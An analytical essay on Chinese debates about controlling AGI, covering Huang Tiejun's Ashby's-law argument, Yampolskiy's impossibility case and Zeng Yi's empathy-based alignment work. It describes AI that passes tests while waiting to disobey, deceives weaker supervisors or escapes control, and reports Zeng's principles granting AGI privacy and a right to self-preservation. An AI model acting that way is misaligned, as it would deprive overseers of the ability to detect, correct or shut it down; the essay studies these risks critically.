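# Huang Tiejun's claim that AGI cannot be controlled, and the approaches of Zeng Yi and Zhang Yaqin

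## The three scientists and what "control" means in the Chinese debate

Huang Tiejun is a computer scientist at Peking University and chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), one of China's best-known AI laboratories. He is known for claiming that humans could not, even in theory, control an artificial general intelligence stronger than themselves. Nobody can predict when such a system will arrive, so preparation has to begin now.

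In October 2023, Huanqiu, the website of the state-run Global Times, published a blunt version of the claim in the essay *通用人工智能发展和治理需同步* ("The development and governance of general AI must keep pace"). BAAI signed the essay as an institution, without Huang's name, so attributing the wording to him personally requires further evidence.

Two other prominent Chinese scientists share a similar worry but propose different remedies. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, would give AI moral capacities. Zhang Yaqin, of Tsinghua University, would set red lines (capabilities or behaviours that no AI system may reach or show), register AI systems and keep the means to shut them down. No direct debate between the three has come to light, so any comparison relies on separate talks, papers and statements, some made years apart, and their positions are likely to overlap.

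### Huang, Zeng and Zhang

Huang was writing about machines that surpass people well before ChatGPT. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay on three senior researchers, traces his interest back to a 2015 article on the "superbrain", a machine that could match or surpass the human brain. Huang saw no fundamental barrier to building one and was mostly optimistic. He thought such a mind might be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than humanity, but said it remained to be seen whether angels or devils would appear. Six years later, the emphasis had shifted to danger. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which Huang wrote with six others, named three sources of risk: models that people cannot interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an autonomous consciousness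 that people cannot control.

Huang chairs BAAI, a state-backed nonprofit that opened in 2018. Admirers call it the "Whampoa Academy of AI", after the military school that trained a generation of Chinese officers in the 1920s, because so many of its people go on to important work elsewhere. It was among the first Chinese organisations to develop large language models, with a system called Wudao. In a 2026 interview, Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, Huang placed the academy between universities, which struggle to assemble money and teams quickly, and companies, which prefer methods others have already proved.

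BAAI also holds a public annual conference. More than 200 scholars and practitioners took part in 2023, according to China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference*. A deputy minister of science and technology spoke at the opening, and the programme included Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, three of the best-known Western voices on AI risk. Two years later, Beijing's mayor gave an opening address, according to Beijing Daily's *BAAI Conference 2025 Opens, Yin Yong Attends and Delivers Remarks* (2025). Logogram judges that BAAI has not been a major producer of safety research, and Huang's priority in the 2026 interview was engineering and scale.

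Zeng Yi is a researcher at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where he directs a centre for AI ethics and governance. He is also one of the leaders of the China AI Safety & Development Association, which China presents as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Much of his public record is in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence. In 2023 Zeng told the UN Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. In April 2026, on a panel with the US senator Bernie Sanders, he said that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. In his slide deck *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, he argues that human values, too,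 must be able to change if people and machines are to share a society.

Zhang Yaqin, who publishes in English as Ya-Qin Zhang, comes from industry. According to his official biography, Tsinghua AIR's *Ya-Qin Zhang*, he spent sixteen years as a Microsoft executive, including time running its research laboratory in Beijing, and was then president of the search company Baidu from 2014 to 2019. He is now a chair professor at Tsinghua and founding dean of its Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). Tsinghua AIR's *大模型及其发展趋势* ("Large models and their development trends") puts true AGI ten or even twenty years away, but describes models that already plan tasks, write code and use tools by themselves.

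Huang and Zeng both signed the March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, asked for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4.

### AGI, superintelligence and alignment

The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean "artificial general intelligence", a hypothetical machine with the full range of human abilities, or merely "general-purpose AI", a system that handles many kinds of task. The translator's note to Zhu's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* explains why that translation uses the second, and a footnote in GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* lists "general artificial intelligence" as a third rendering. A Chinese city that announces support for 通用人工智能 may therefore want better chatbots and factory software, not a machine that surpasses its makers.

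In its Huanqiu essay, BAAI distinguishes the two meanings. General-purpose AI (GAI) is what the media and the public usually have in mind. AGI is a system that matches and surpasses humans in every respect, adapts to its surroundings and can complete any task a human can. BAAI would encourage GAI and strictly guard against AGI, but it says nobody can predict when GAI will turn into AGI.

Huang defines AGI somewhat differently in the Geopolitechs interview. He says it already exists if the term means a system that can do a wide variety of tasks as humans do. If it means AI with self-awareness, which he considers the stricter, original concept, it does not exist yet, or the question is at least open. A machine could plausibly have self-awareness without all-round superiority, or the reverse. The claim that people cannot control a stronger system depends on AGI in the sense of superiority.

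Superintelligence usually means AI that is more advanced than AGI and far exceeds humans in all cognitive abilities. Chinese usage does not always distinguish the two. BAAI's essay gives "super AI" as another name for AGI, and in a 2024 interview that MIRI quotes, Zeng warned that "AGI or superintelligence" might see humans as humans see ants.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and conduct fit human intentions and values, so that people have little reason to stop it. Control means that people can stop or correct a system whatever its goals are. In their paper, Liu and colleagues recommended tight limits on AGI's underlying values and also proposed giving it human ones, so Huang's own work included the idea of shaping a system's values by 2021.

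### *Kekong* and *shikong*

Official discussion mostly uses two Chinese words. *Kekong* (可控), "controllable", is the older and has the looser meaning. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, points out that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The 2021 paper shows how these meanings can appear side by side. Its subject is a machine with a will of its own, but it appeared in a journal feature on "safe, independent and controllable" AI, and "independent and controllable" is a stock phrase for technology that does not rely on foreign suppliers.

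The political sense of "control" also applies to AGI. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American think tank, interprets Beijing's AGI programme as an attempt to secure "sovereign control of general intelligence" and to bind the models to party-state governance. A system could be fully *kekong* in that sense, made in China and compliant with censorship, even if its operators could not stop it in an emergency.

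Chinese literature has no established definition of *shikong* (失控), "loss of control", for AI, according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) from Tsinghua University's CISS. Writers generally treat the term as the opposite of control, so its meaning depends on what they mean by control. Li Qiang, the scholar of military law who wrote the entry (not the premier of the same name), proposes defining an AI system as out of control when it fails to operate according to the objectives humans intended, or when humans cannot effectively oversee and intervene in its operation.

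The "or" makes this definition very broad. A delivery robot that heads for the wrong building has failed to follow human objectives, so it is out of control under the first half of the definition, even if anyone nearby can switch it off. Huang's claim concerns the second half, where people have lost the ability to intervene. The glossary broadens the term further by including terrorists who learn from a model how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, even though the model may be doing exactly what its user asks.

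Li's more original suggestion comes from international law, which has two tests for whether a state controls an armed group. "Overall control" requires the state to finance, train, equip or support the group and also to organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. Li thinks both could apply to AI by analogy. A company that trains an AI agent, plans its work and then leaves it to run overnight would probably have overall control, but might have effective control of very few of its actions. Much of the argument about whether humans can control a stronger machine depends on which kind of control is required, because people could not approve every step of a system that works far faster than they do.

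### What the government asks for

China's official position, which predates the current alarm, is that AI must stay under human control. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press the stop button at critical moments. Zeng addressed the same meeting. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, read the speech as a sign of official concern about extreme risks in its newsletter *AI Safety in China #1*, but left open whether the Chinese government, or any other, would act on that concern.

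That October, China proposed its Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road forum in Beijing. Its eleven points cover development, security and governance. According to BAAI's summary in Huanqiu, one calls on developers to make AI easier to explain and predict, keep it always under human control, and build systems that people can audit, supervise, trace and trust. BAAI wrote the essay to welcome this initiative, but also says in it that controlling a stronger AGI is impossible in theory. The two positions are consistent only if nobody builds such an AGI, or if "always under human control" applies to GAI alone. BAAI's advice to encourage GAI and guard against AGI suggests the first reading, although the essay does not call for a ban.

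Later documents are more explicit about what the state fears. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the Tsinghua CISS glossary quotes at length, describes a future AI that suddenly becomes much more intelligent, acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. It proposes measures ranging from value alignment to having developers regularly test models for signs that they could escape control.

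On 17 July 2026, in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, his keynote to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi (2026) called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Near the end, he added that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (*shikong*). Arcesati believes this is the first time Xi is known to have used *shikong* about AI specifically. He had applied it to future technologies in general at a Politburo study session in January.

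Analysts disagree about how much to read into the phrase. MIRI takes it as a warning that AI could escape human control, and puts it first in a list of signs that China would cooperate on the problem. Arcesati, writing for DigiChina, grants that Xi probably meant AI systems running amok, and thinks his mention of "inherent and secondary risks" may hint at worry about flawed model design. But she finds it unclear whether China's leaders share foreign safety researchers' concern about alignment. She thinks an essay in the party's main theory journal the day before suggests a wider idea of human control, one that includes preserving human judgement and power. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, in the same forum, sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" now that Chinese models are near the frontier, and leaves open whether the motive is strategic or opportunistic. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy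 Trivium China expects a more mundane outcome, with heavier testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish.

The speech supports the careful readers' interpretation. Xi never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and he spends far more of the speech on open source, economic growth and help for developing countries. The official summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), includes the demand for human control but omits the line about loss of control. The ministry may have cut the line only for length, but the omission hardly suggests that it saw the line as the speech's main message.

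Beijing is nonetheless familiar with the idea that a machine could escape its makers' control, which the 2025 framework describes explicitly. Within weeks of the speech, Xue Lan, a Tsinghua governance scholar who helps lead the AI safety association with Zeng, told the party's newspaper that loss of control was the most concerning category of AI risk. In that interview, translated by Pekingnology (2026), Xue said humanity must keep ultimate control and must avoid a stage at which AI improves itself without human engineers.

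### Whether the scientists mean what they say

Huang, Zeng and Zhang all speak inside this official frame, so their words may not be entirely their own. By Logogram's sensible rule of thumb, prominent Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting party guidelines, and some will repeat a message on instruction. Where the leadership has not settled its view, they have considerable room, and what they choose to say is some evidence of what they think. According to the newsletter, talk of AI risk is probably not a show for foreigners, because most of the statements it collected were in Chinese, for Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad. Vanity is a likelier distortion, according to Logogram, since some experts may want to be counted among the world's farsighted technologists. There is more reason to suspect this motive when an expert's interest is recent and thin.

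Huang does fairly well by this standard. His interest goes back to 2015, though Logogram found parts of the 2021 paper muddled. The argument from audience is weaker for Zeng, since several of his best-known remarks were addressed to the UN or to Americans. But he has said similar things in China. In early 2026 he told a People's Daily commentator that safety should come first with superintelligence. China Daily published excerpts in English as *Superintelligence development* (2026), noting that the views were not necessarily its own.

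If any of the three scientists agrees with the official line, that is weak evidence of what he believes, because a Chinese scientist risks nothing by saying that AI should stay under human control. Saying that people could not control a stronger AGI even in theory is a little riskier, so it is better evidence, although BAAI was careful to say it in an essay praising the government's initiative.

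## Huang Tiejun's argument that a stronger intelligence cannot be controlled

Huang had most of the materials for this argument years before BAAI published it. At first they made him hopeful.

### From the superbrain to the treacherous turn

According to Logogram's summary of the 2015 "superbrain" article, Huang argued that machines might overtake people because engineers could reproduce the workings of the brain, data for machine learning was accumulating, and electronic devices had advantages over living tissue. A machine could also run without a break, cooperate with any number of others and keep improving its own design. He expected the world to know by 2025 whether machines could surpass humans, and he hoped that humanity would escape its bodily limits and merge into the superbrain's "even more magnificent" evolution.

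A machine that never rests and keeps redesigning itself would also be hard to stop. Liu and colleagues focused on this problem in a 2021 paper funded by a consulting project of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Huang was the sixth of seven authors, so the paper is good evidence that he was willing to put his name to these ideas, though he might have expressed them differently.

The paper names three sources of risk, and the uncontrollable "autonomous consciousness" leads most directly to the later claim. People would design the first version of an AGI and could control it well. But the system could then write the rules for its own development, possibly much more efficiently than people could, and each round of improvement would speed up the next. Eventually it would be far beyond human understanding.

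Liu and colleagues also warned of a "treacherous turn", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. While an AI is weak, people can control it and have little to fear. Once it is conscious and surpasses them in every ability, nobody can be sure that it will keep obeying. They doubted that testing the system early and watching how it behaves would be an effective precaution, because an AGI could analyse its situation and adapt its strategy. A system that was waiting to disobey could produce the same test results as a reliable one, so passing the tests does not show that a system will continue to behave well.

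The 2021 paper Huang co-wrote treated control as very hard but worth planning for. It proposed explicit limits on what an AGI may do, continuous monitoring of its actions, and an outside mechanism to interrupt any action that conflicts with human values. It also proposed that AGI serve people passively instead of learning on its own initiative. The paper acknowledged how hard it would be to choose an AGI's motives in advance or load it with human values. A machine whose goal was to make people smile might stimulate their facial muscles instead of making them happy, and reproducing human values properly might require emulating a whole brain. According to the paper, an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly makes itself more intelligent, would be catastrophic by default, so humanity should "design a controlled intelligence explosion".

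### The 2023 essay

Two years later, in its Huanqiu essay, BAAI went further. Its argument has roughly five steps:

1. Any effective control system must be as complex as the system it controls. BAAI calls this "Ashby's law".
2. An AGI stronger than humans would be more complex than humans.
3. Humans therefore could not control it, even in theory, and in the extreme case they could go extinct.
4. Nobody can predict when GAI will turn into AGI.
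5. Countries therefore have to start now, both on strategies for AGI and on the question of how GAI might evolve into it.

BAAI argues that humans cannot control an AGI because it is stronger than they are. This follows only if greater strength means greater complexity, a second step that BAAI leaves unstated. But a system can be stronger than humans without being more complex, as with a chess program that beats the people who wrote it but that any of them can still close.

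The call to start preparing now is justified even if control is possible, as long as control might fail and nobody would see the moment coming.

It is hard to say how much of this is Huang's own view. No version of the essay under his name has been found, nor has a text of his closing remarks at the safety forum of BAAI's June 2023 conference. He was the academy's director at the time, so he probably did not strongly disagree with the essay. But he was milder that June in Science and Technology Daily's *AI Regulation Needs Global Commitment* (2023), where he said that the unpredictability of AI is a big challenge, "but that doesn't mean people can't manage AI". He added that humans are also "unpredictable intelligent systems", and that societies have long used ethics, laws and regulations to govern them.

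Huang may have had present-day AI in mind, or meant something looser by "manage" than BAAI meant by "control". Either reading would reconcile the two statements. But the comparison with human society does not help much with a stronger AGI. Laws work on unpredictable people partly because people are roughly equal in ability, and a police force can outnumber and outthink almost any single criminal. The police could not count on doing the same with an AGI that surpassed every officer in every respect.

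### What Ashby's law shows

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), set out the law of requisite variety in the 1950s. It applies to a regulator, meaning anything that tries to keep a result within bounds while disturbances push it away. In the simplest version, one response never turns two different disturbances into the same outcome. Then:

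number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

Suppose a storm can add any whole number of litres from 1 to 12 to a tank, and an operator can drain 0, 4 or 8 litres. With 12 disturbances and 3 responses, the operator cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below 4. The operator can reach this minimum by draining nothing when the storm adds 1 to 4 litres, 4 litres when it adds 5 to 8, and 8 litres when it adds 9 to 12. The tank then always ends with 1 to 4 extra litres.

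No strategy can do better than this, because with only three responses for 12 disturbances, at least one response has to serve for four or more of them, and each of those leads to a different outcome. The operator can therefore control the tank if anything from 1 to 4 extra litres is acceptable, but not if it must end with exactly 1. Four acceptable outcomes are not always enough, because the operator also has to be able to reach them. An operator who needed between 9 and 12 extra litres could not get them after a light shower, because drains only remove water.

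BAAI's version requires the controller to be as complex as the thing it controls, which is a different and much stronger claim than Ashby's law. Ashby's law compares a controller's responses with the disturbances it faces, and whether control succeeds depends on how many outcomes are acceptable. A thermostat is far simpler than the air in a room, yet it controls the temperature well enough because nobody needs it to control the individual molecules. Similarly, people might be able to keep an AGI from producing a few forbidden results without following all its reasoning.

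People can also use tools to increase the number of responses they have. Power station operators, for example, rely on automatic systems to watch most of the valves. BAAI accepts this principle in the same essay, supporting "regulating technology with technology" and using AI to guard against the risks of AI. But a tool strong enough to supervise a stronger AGI may itself need supervision.

Designers can also reduce the disturbances before the system runs, by denying it an internet connection, money or the means to copy itself. A zookeeper could not win a fight with a tiger but can contain it in a cage, because the cage limits what the tiger can do.

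All three objections are weaker when the disturbance comes from an intelligent system rather than a storm. If an operator can handle 11 of 12 equally likely disturbances, a random one will defeat the operator one time in 12, but an opponent who knows which one the operator can't handle can use it every time. A stronger intelligence might also find moves that nobody had listed. If it pours 13 litres into the tank, an operator who was fully prepared for 12 has no adequate response. Restrictions that contain a system today may also fail after it improves itself, or after its owners connect it to the internet to make it more useful.

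So the law supports the conditional claim that people will lose control if a stronger AGI can produce more kinds of harmful move than people and their tools can answer, and if few outcomes are acceptable. Those conditions may well hold for some systems, but the law alone cannot establish that they hold for every AGI stronger than humans, so calling control "impossible in theory" is too strong.

### Yampolskiy's longer case

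The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He begins by pointing out that computer scientists normally check that a problem does not belong to a class of unsolvable ones before they invest in solving it, yet he knows of no proof, or even rigorous argument, that the AI control problem is solvable in principle. This is a fair complaint about the field, but it does not prove that control is impossible.

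Yampolskiy then concentrates on what he considers the likely worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, because anyone who could control such a system could also control the easier ones. But if we failed to control it, we could infer little about the rest. Yampolskiy grants that people can fully control a simple program for playing tic-tac-toe, and he leaves the cases in between, which include most of what BAAI calls GAI, to later work.

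Huang also sets a very strict standard. He thinks people can at best make AI safer, never 100% safe, and that this is not enough when humanity's survival is at stake. In the tank example, he accepts almost no outcomes and wants the operator never to miss. Such a strict standard makes pessimism much easier to justify, with or without Ashby's law. Someone willing to accept a small risk of failure could agree with most of his argument and still think control worth attempting.

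Yampolskiy is more useful than BAAI on the available methods. Capability control limits what a system can do, for example with a restricted environment, an off switch or tripwires. Motivational control tries to give it motives that do not lead to harm. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that capability control is at best temporary, which counts against relying on the tiger's cage for long. He also quotes Gans's point that an AI that switches on a stronger AI would face a control problem of its own. This counts against supervising an AGI with a still stronger one. A system with good motives would need much less supervision, and the argument from Ashby's law does not rule out such a system. Zeng's proposal for moral AI is an attempt to build one.

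Yampolskiy also quotes a warning about the word "impossible" from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent American writer on AI risk. The word can mean that someone has a mathematical proof from stated axioms, or only "I can't see any way to do that." A claim that nobody can build a friendly AI covers every design anyone might think of, and one counterexample would refute it. Yampolskiy aims to show impossibility in the mathematical sense. BAAI's phrase "in theory" suggests that it means this too, but its one-sentence appeal to Ashby's law supports only the weaker sense.

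### Spears, shields and BAAI's own research

Huang's practical advice is less drastic than his theory. He supported the six-month pause in 2023, and *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the website of a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, lists him among its signatories. In mid-2025 he credited the pause letter with delaying GPT-5. Logogram finds this implausible, since OpenAI had released several major models in the meantime, including its first reasoning model, o1.

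In the same 2025 interview he argued against slowing down. Asked whether work on capabilities and work on safety were contradictory, he replied that people should not blunt a spear for fear that it is too sharp, but should build stronger shields. (The Chinese word for "contradiction", *maodun*, literally means "spear-shield".) He gave no sign of regretting his support for the six-month pause. Logogram points out that such a pause would interrupt the development of new capabilities without reducing existing ones.

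Huang has elsewhere called for as much investment in responding to risks as in development, though he doubted that anyone would manage it. Equal investment would be a large change, and a sensible one if defence can work. But if people cannot control a stronger AGI even in theory, no defence will be strong enough. Huang's advice makes sense for GAI, for the years before AGI arrives, or if he never meant "impossible" literally.

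According to Logogram, Huang has consistently forecast since 2015 that AGI will arrive around 2045. In 2024 he predicted that within 20 years AI would be able to do anything humans can, orders of magnitude faster, and wondered what would be left for people to do. In its Huanqiu essay, BAAI expects large models to bring 10 to 20 years of economic benefit, a period that would end at about the same time. A rough forecast is compatible with BAAI's view that nobody can predict the transition, as long as nobody relies on 2045 as the exact date.

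Huang also worries about slow dangers. He has said that an atomic bomb frightens people into acting at once, while pollution from chemical fertiliser builds up before anyone measures it properly. He puts the spread of low-quality text from language models in the same category as fertiliser pollution.

BAAI has done little to build the shields. Logogram complains that the academy's use of its resources does not seem to match Huang's position, and an independent count is consistent with that. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) identified 11 key Chinese groups in frontier AI safety, and BAAI is not among the groups it names. To qualify, a group needed a researcher who had been among the last two or three authors on at least three relevant papers in about a year. The count leaves out work on smaller models and anything BAAI has done since May 2024.

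BAAI had promised more. In the 2023 essay it committed to studying how to explain models, make them robust, align them with human values and test their safety. At its conference that June, Zhang Hongjiang, then BAAI's chair, told Knight (2023) that there would "definitely" be more work on alignment, but added that the academy had long focused on more immediate risks. China Policy reports that BAAI also used the event to release a new family of open-source models, including the text generator Aquila and the image generator Emu, and a system for evaluating models.

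### The 2026 interview

In February 2026, *Nature* published BAAI's paper on a later version, Emu3, which led to the interview with Huang that Geopolitechs translated. He sounded much less worried in it. He said AGI "has already been realized to a certain extent" and that today's large models are more capable than many humans.

Huang does not think builders need to understand what they build. The Wright brothers flew before aerodynamics was mature, and people who wait for a complete theory might not build AI even in 300 years. He said he used to think more rigidly about this and had "liberated" himself.

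The change of definition removes part of the conflict with Huang's 2023 position. The AI he says already exists is roughly what BAAI calls GAI, so he can celebrate it and still want to guard against a machine that surpasses people in everything.

But Huang also says that the present method, training a model to predict the next piece of its data, leads towards AGI, and he wants to push it further. He expects scale to keep bringing gains as long as developers can add deeper scientific data. BAAI warned that nobody could tell when GAI would become AGI. Anyone who accepts both statements and still pushes the method further is working towards AGI without being able to tell when he has reached it. Huang's stricter definition, which includes a test of self-awareness, does not help to identify that point.

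His point about understanding is harder to reconcile with the earlier warnings. He says only that people can build AI without understanding it, which leaves open whether they could control it. The comparison with aeroplanes doesn't settle that question, because early designers could learn from a crash and build a better aeroplane, while the makers of a stronger AGI might not get a second attempt if BAAI is right about it.

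In the Geopolitechs interview, Huang says that "true intelligence has infinite complexity" to explain why any test gives only a partial view of a model. This strengthens the case for worry, though he doesn't say so, because by BAAI's version of Ashby's law no finite controller could match such a system. The questions were about the *Nature* paper and the route to AGI, so his silence about control is only weak evidence that he has changed his mind. Still, the paper he signed in 2021 listed models that people cannot interpret among the sources of danger, and in 2026 he was content to leave the principles behind them to "future researchers".

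## Zeng Yi's proposal to give AI moral capacities

Zeng Yi has spent years studying how to build a machine that would not want to harm people. He wants AI to acquire a sense of self, then empathy, and eventually a morality of its own.

### Why Zeng distrusts rules from outside

The usual way to give a language model human values is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's answers, and the model is trained to give more answers like the ones they rate highly. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) expect this to fail with superintelligence, because people will no longer be able to judge the answers well enough. Other researchers have tried having a weaker AI supervise a stronger one, and a model at the level of GPT-2 brought out much of GPT-4's ability. Zeng and colleagues doubt that this will work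 for superintelligence. The stronger model might deceive a supervisor too weak to notice, or see no reason to keep accepting supervision.

They also object that a system trained only to obey doesn't understand what the rules are for, so it can fail badly in situations the rules don't cover. In his slides, Zeng adds that an AI that evolves by itself might learn to exploit human limitations, change its own goal, or cheat people without their noticing. Rules that constrained the first version might not constrain later ones.

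Zeng bases this on a philosophical argument that draws on the Ming dynasty thinker Wang Yangming and on Descartes. He argues that an AI has no good or evil in it before training, and that training on human data puts in both. Developers then use human feedback to try to teach it to tell them apart, but knowing the difference requires understanding, understanding requires thinking, and thinking requires a self, which current AI lacks. He made a similar point to the Shanghai newspaper Wen Hui Bao in 2023, saying that a chatbot that asks how to help when a user says they are unhappy has only connected one piece of text with another.

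The last step of the argument is weak. Descartes inferred from his thinking that he existed, but it doesn't follow that a thing needs a sense of self before it can think. Zeng and colleagues also cite evidence that language models can already understand and induce false beliefs in others. That takes some grasp of other minds, yet by Zeng's account these models have no self. His practical worry still holds, though, because a system could understand people very well without caring about them.

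He proposes instead that AI develop a sequence of capacities. It would first learn to perceive its own body and the effects of its actions, then to distinguish itself from others, infer what they think and share what they feel. Altruism and moral intuition are supposed to develop from these capacities, and moral reasoning to build on them. Zeng and his colleagues model the sequence on evolution, following the view that morality began with mammals caring for their young and gradually spread to mates, kin and larger groups. The group's work on some of the early steps includes a robot that recognises itself in a mirror and a model that reproduces the rubber hand illusion, in which people come to feel that a fake hand is their own.

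### From red lines to symbiosis

Zeng wants to keep red lines while moving from "passive" risk prevention to "active" symbiosis. In the slides that describe this move, he also insists on "meaningful and sufficient human control", and he has helped to write red lines himself.

In *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, Zeng, Guan and colleagues favor both preventive and constructive thinking about advanced AI. Preventive thinking starts from distrust and sets limits that should hold even if the AI's internal mechanisms fail. Constructive thinking starts from the belief that humans and AI can eventually live in harmony, and tries to get AI to understand and share human values. They propose four red lines. The first forbids AI from bypassing or misleading human oversight, because people could not enforce the others without it. The other three forbid AI from helping anyone target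 masses of people without their consent, from rewriting the operating rules of infrastructure, and from doing independent research on technologies that don't benefit humanity.

The fullest account of the harmony is the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023), which Zeng drafted with two colleagues. It describes an imagined society with at least nine kinds of life, including ordinary humans, digital copies of humans, animals, plants, AGI and superintelligence. The document classes AGI and superintelligence as alive, unlike today's "machine intelligence".

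The proposal sets duties for both AI and humans. AGI and superintelligence must match or exceed humans in empathy and altruism, obey the law, and neither harm humans nor stand by while they come to harm. They may protect their own existence as long as this endangers nobody else and no court has lawfully decided otherwise. Humans must respect an AI's privacy unless it poses an actual challenge to human safety. They may not threaten the survival of AGI or superintelligence as a group for their own benefit, unless human existence is at extreme risk.

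These duties would make control harder. An engineer who suspects that an AGI is planning something harmful would want to read its internal states and perhaps switch it off, but the principles give the AGI some claim to privacy and to life. The exceptions for human safety help only if people can recognise the danger before they read those internal states.

The drafters were also rather hopeful about superintelligence. They reasoned that because it would surpass humans in every cognitive ability, it would probably far surpass them in empathy and altruism too. But the cognitive ability to read another person's feelings, which a good torturer may have, is different from caring about that person. By 2025 Zeng and colleagues were more careful, and warned that an AI could use its insight into human minds to deceive and manipulate people. In the February 2026 interview that China Daily excerpted,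 Zeng said that people hope superintelligence will be "super-altruistic", then asked what would happen if it turned out "super-malevolent".

### How oversight and conscience are meant to fit together

In the 2025 paper, Zeng and colleagues try to combine the two approaches in what they call "super co-alignment", which has an external and an internal part.

The external half is oversight. Automated tools test the AI's values, find where they differ from human values, explain why and correct them. Humans make the final decision. The standards change as human values change, and the safeguards would differ between early and later stages of the AI's development.

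In the internal half of Zeng's proposal, the AI develops a self, then empathy, then morality. This is meant to cover situations that no overseer foresaw, because the AI would understand why it should help someone. Oversight is needed because, when values conflict, an AI acting on its own idea of justice may choose something people would reject. People therefore have to set priorities and some boundaries the AI may never cross.

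They use theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, to illustrate why neither half is enough. An AI needs it to tell what people really intend, but an AI with a great deal of it can also work out what its overseers will fail to notice.

Zeng and colleagues think both halves must be in place while AI "remains controllable". They compare today's AI to a child, who should learn empathy while young. They hope that a system that has accumulated its own experiences would keep some empathy for humans and weaker AIs as it grows stronger.

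After that, they expect a superintelligence to leave conventional human values behind, because they see "no reasonable logic" by which it would keep them. They also expect it to demand rights and help design a new set of values. They think humans would have to adapt too, partly because how people treat nature and AI will shape how a superintelligence treats people. Yenching Academy's *Zeng Yi* summarises a November 2025 lecture in which Zeng asked whether people who fear what a super AI might do to them had ever thought of protecting ants.

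A superintelligence need not take its morals from human conduct, good or bad, though the idea is appealing. The bargain also looks uneven, because Zeng notes in his slides that AI can adapt quickly while human minds change slowly. In practice, people might mostly follow AI's lead.

### The agent and the vat

Zeng's group has tested a small part of this in a simulation based on a famous Chinese story, in which a child falls into a large water vat and the young Sima Guang smashes the vat to save him. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), with Zeng as senior author, describe the simulation in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*.

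An agent moves around a seven-by-five grid. It earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 points for every step. It can also smash any vat next to it, and in four of the six layouts one vat has a person inside. The task itself neither rewards a rescue nor penalizes breaking a vat.

The researchers added two further terms to the agent's reward. To calculate them, the program invents many random reward schemes for the same grid and learns how much each situation would be worth under each scheme. Since the agent can get stuck in a vat itself during training, it learns what that does to its prospects. It then applies these values to the other person's position:

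empathy reward = average over all schemes of (value of the other's position if the agent acts − value if it does nothing)

Freeing someone opens up more possible futures, so it should raise this average. The second term penalizes actions that lower the agent's own imagined values, such as breaking a vat for no reason. Apart from a scaling factor, the combined reward is the task reward minus the weighted damage penalty plus the weighted empathy reward.

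Tong and colleagues compared agents with different combinations of these terms. The rescue rates over the last 100 training episodes were:

| Position of the trapped person | Task reward only | Task + damage penalty | Task + empathy | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the agent's way | 98.7% | 0.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Off to the side | 0% | 0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Near the route, with an empty vat as well | 0.3% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
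| Reachable by a detour that spares an empty vat | 3.5% | 0% | 100% | 99.7% |

The 98.7% in the first row is accidental, because the ordinary agent breaks that vat to take a shortcut. An earlier method, Empathy DQN, judges another's situation using the agent's own strategy for its task. It rescued people close to the agent's route but did poorly when a rescue required a detour.

The column for the damage penalty supports Zeng's complaint about prohibitions, because an agent that has learned only to avoid damage leaves the vat intact and the person trapped inside. With empathy alone, the agent smashed almost every vat in the simplest layout with nobody trapped. The full version left 99.2% of the vats intact there. In the other layout with nobody trapped, it left only 66.6% intact, compared with 49.9% for the ordinary agent. This modest improvement fits poorly with the paper's description of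 an agent that walks round the vats in that layout.

The result is weaker evidence that a conscience can develop from within. The agent became altruistic because the researchers wrote a term for other people's prospects into its reward and chose how heavily to weight it. Most weights they tried worked about equally well, but with the smallest one the agent went back to smashing empty vats for shortcuts. The trapped person never moves, hides anything or disagrees about what would help. Tong and colleagues call the environment insufficiently complex and acknowledge that their mechanism does not require the agent to understand morality.

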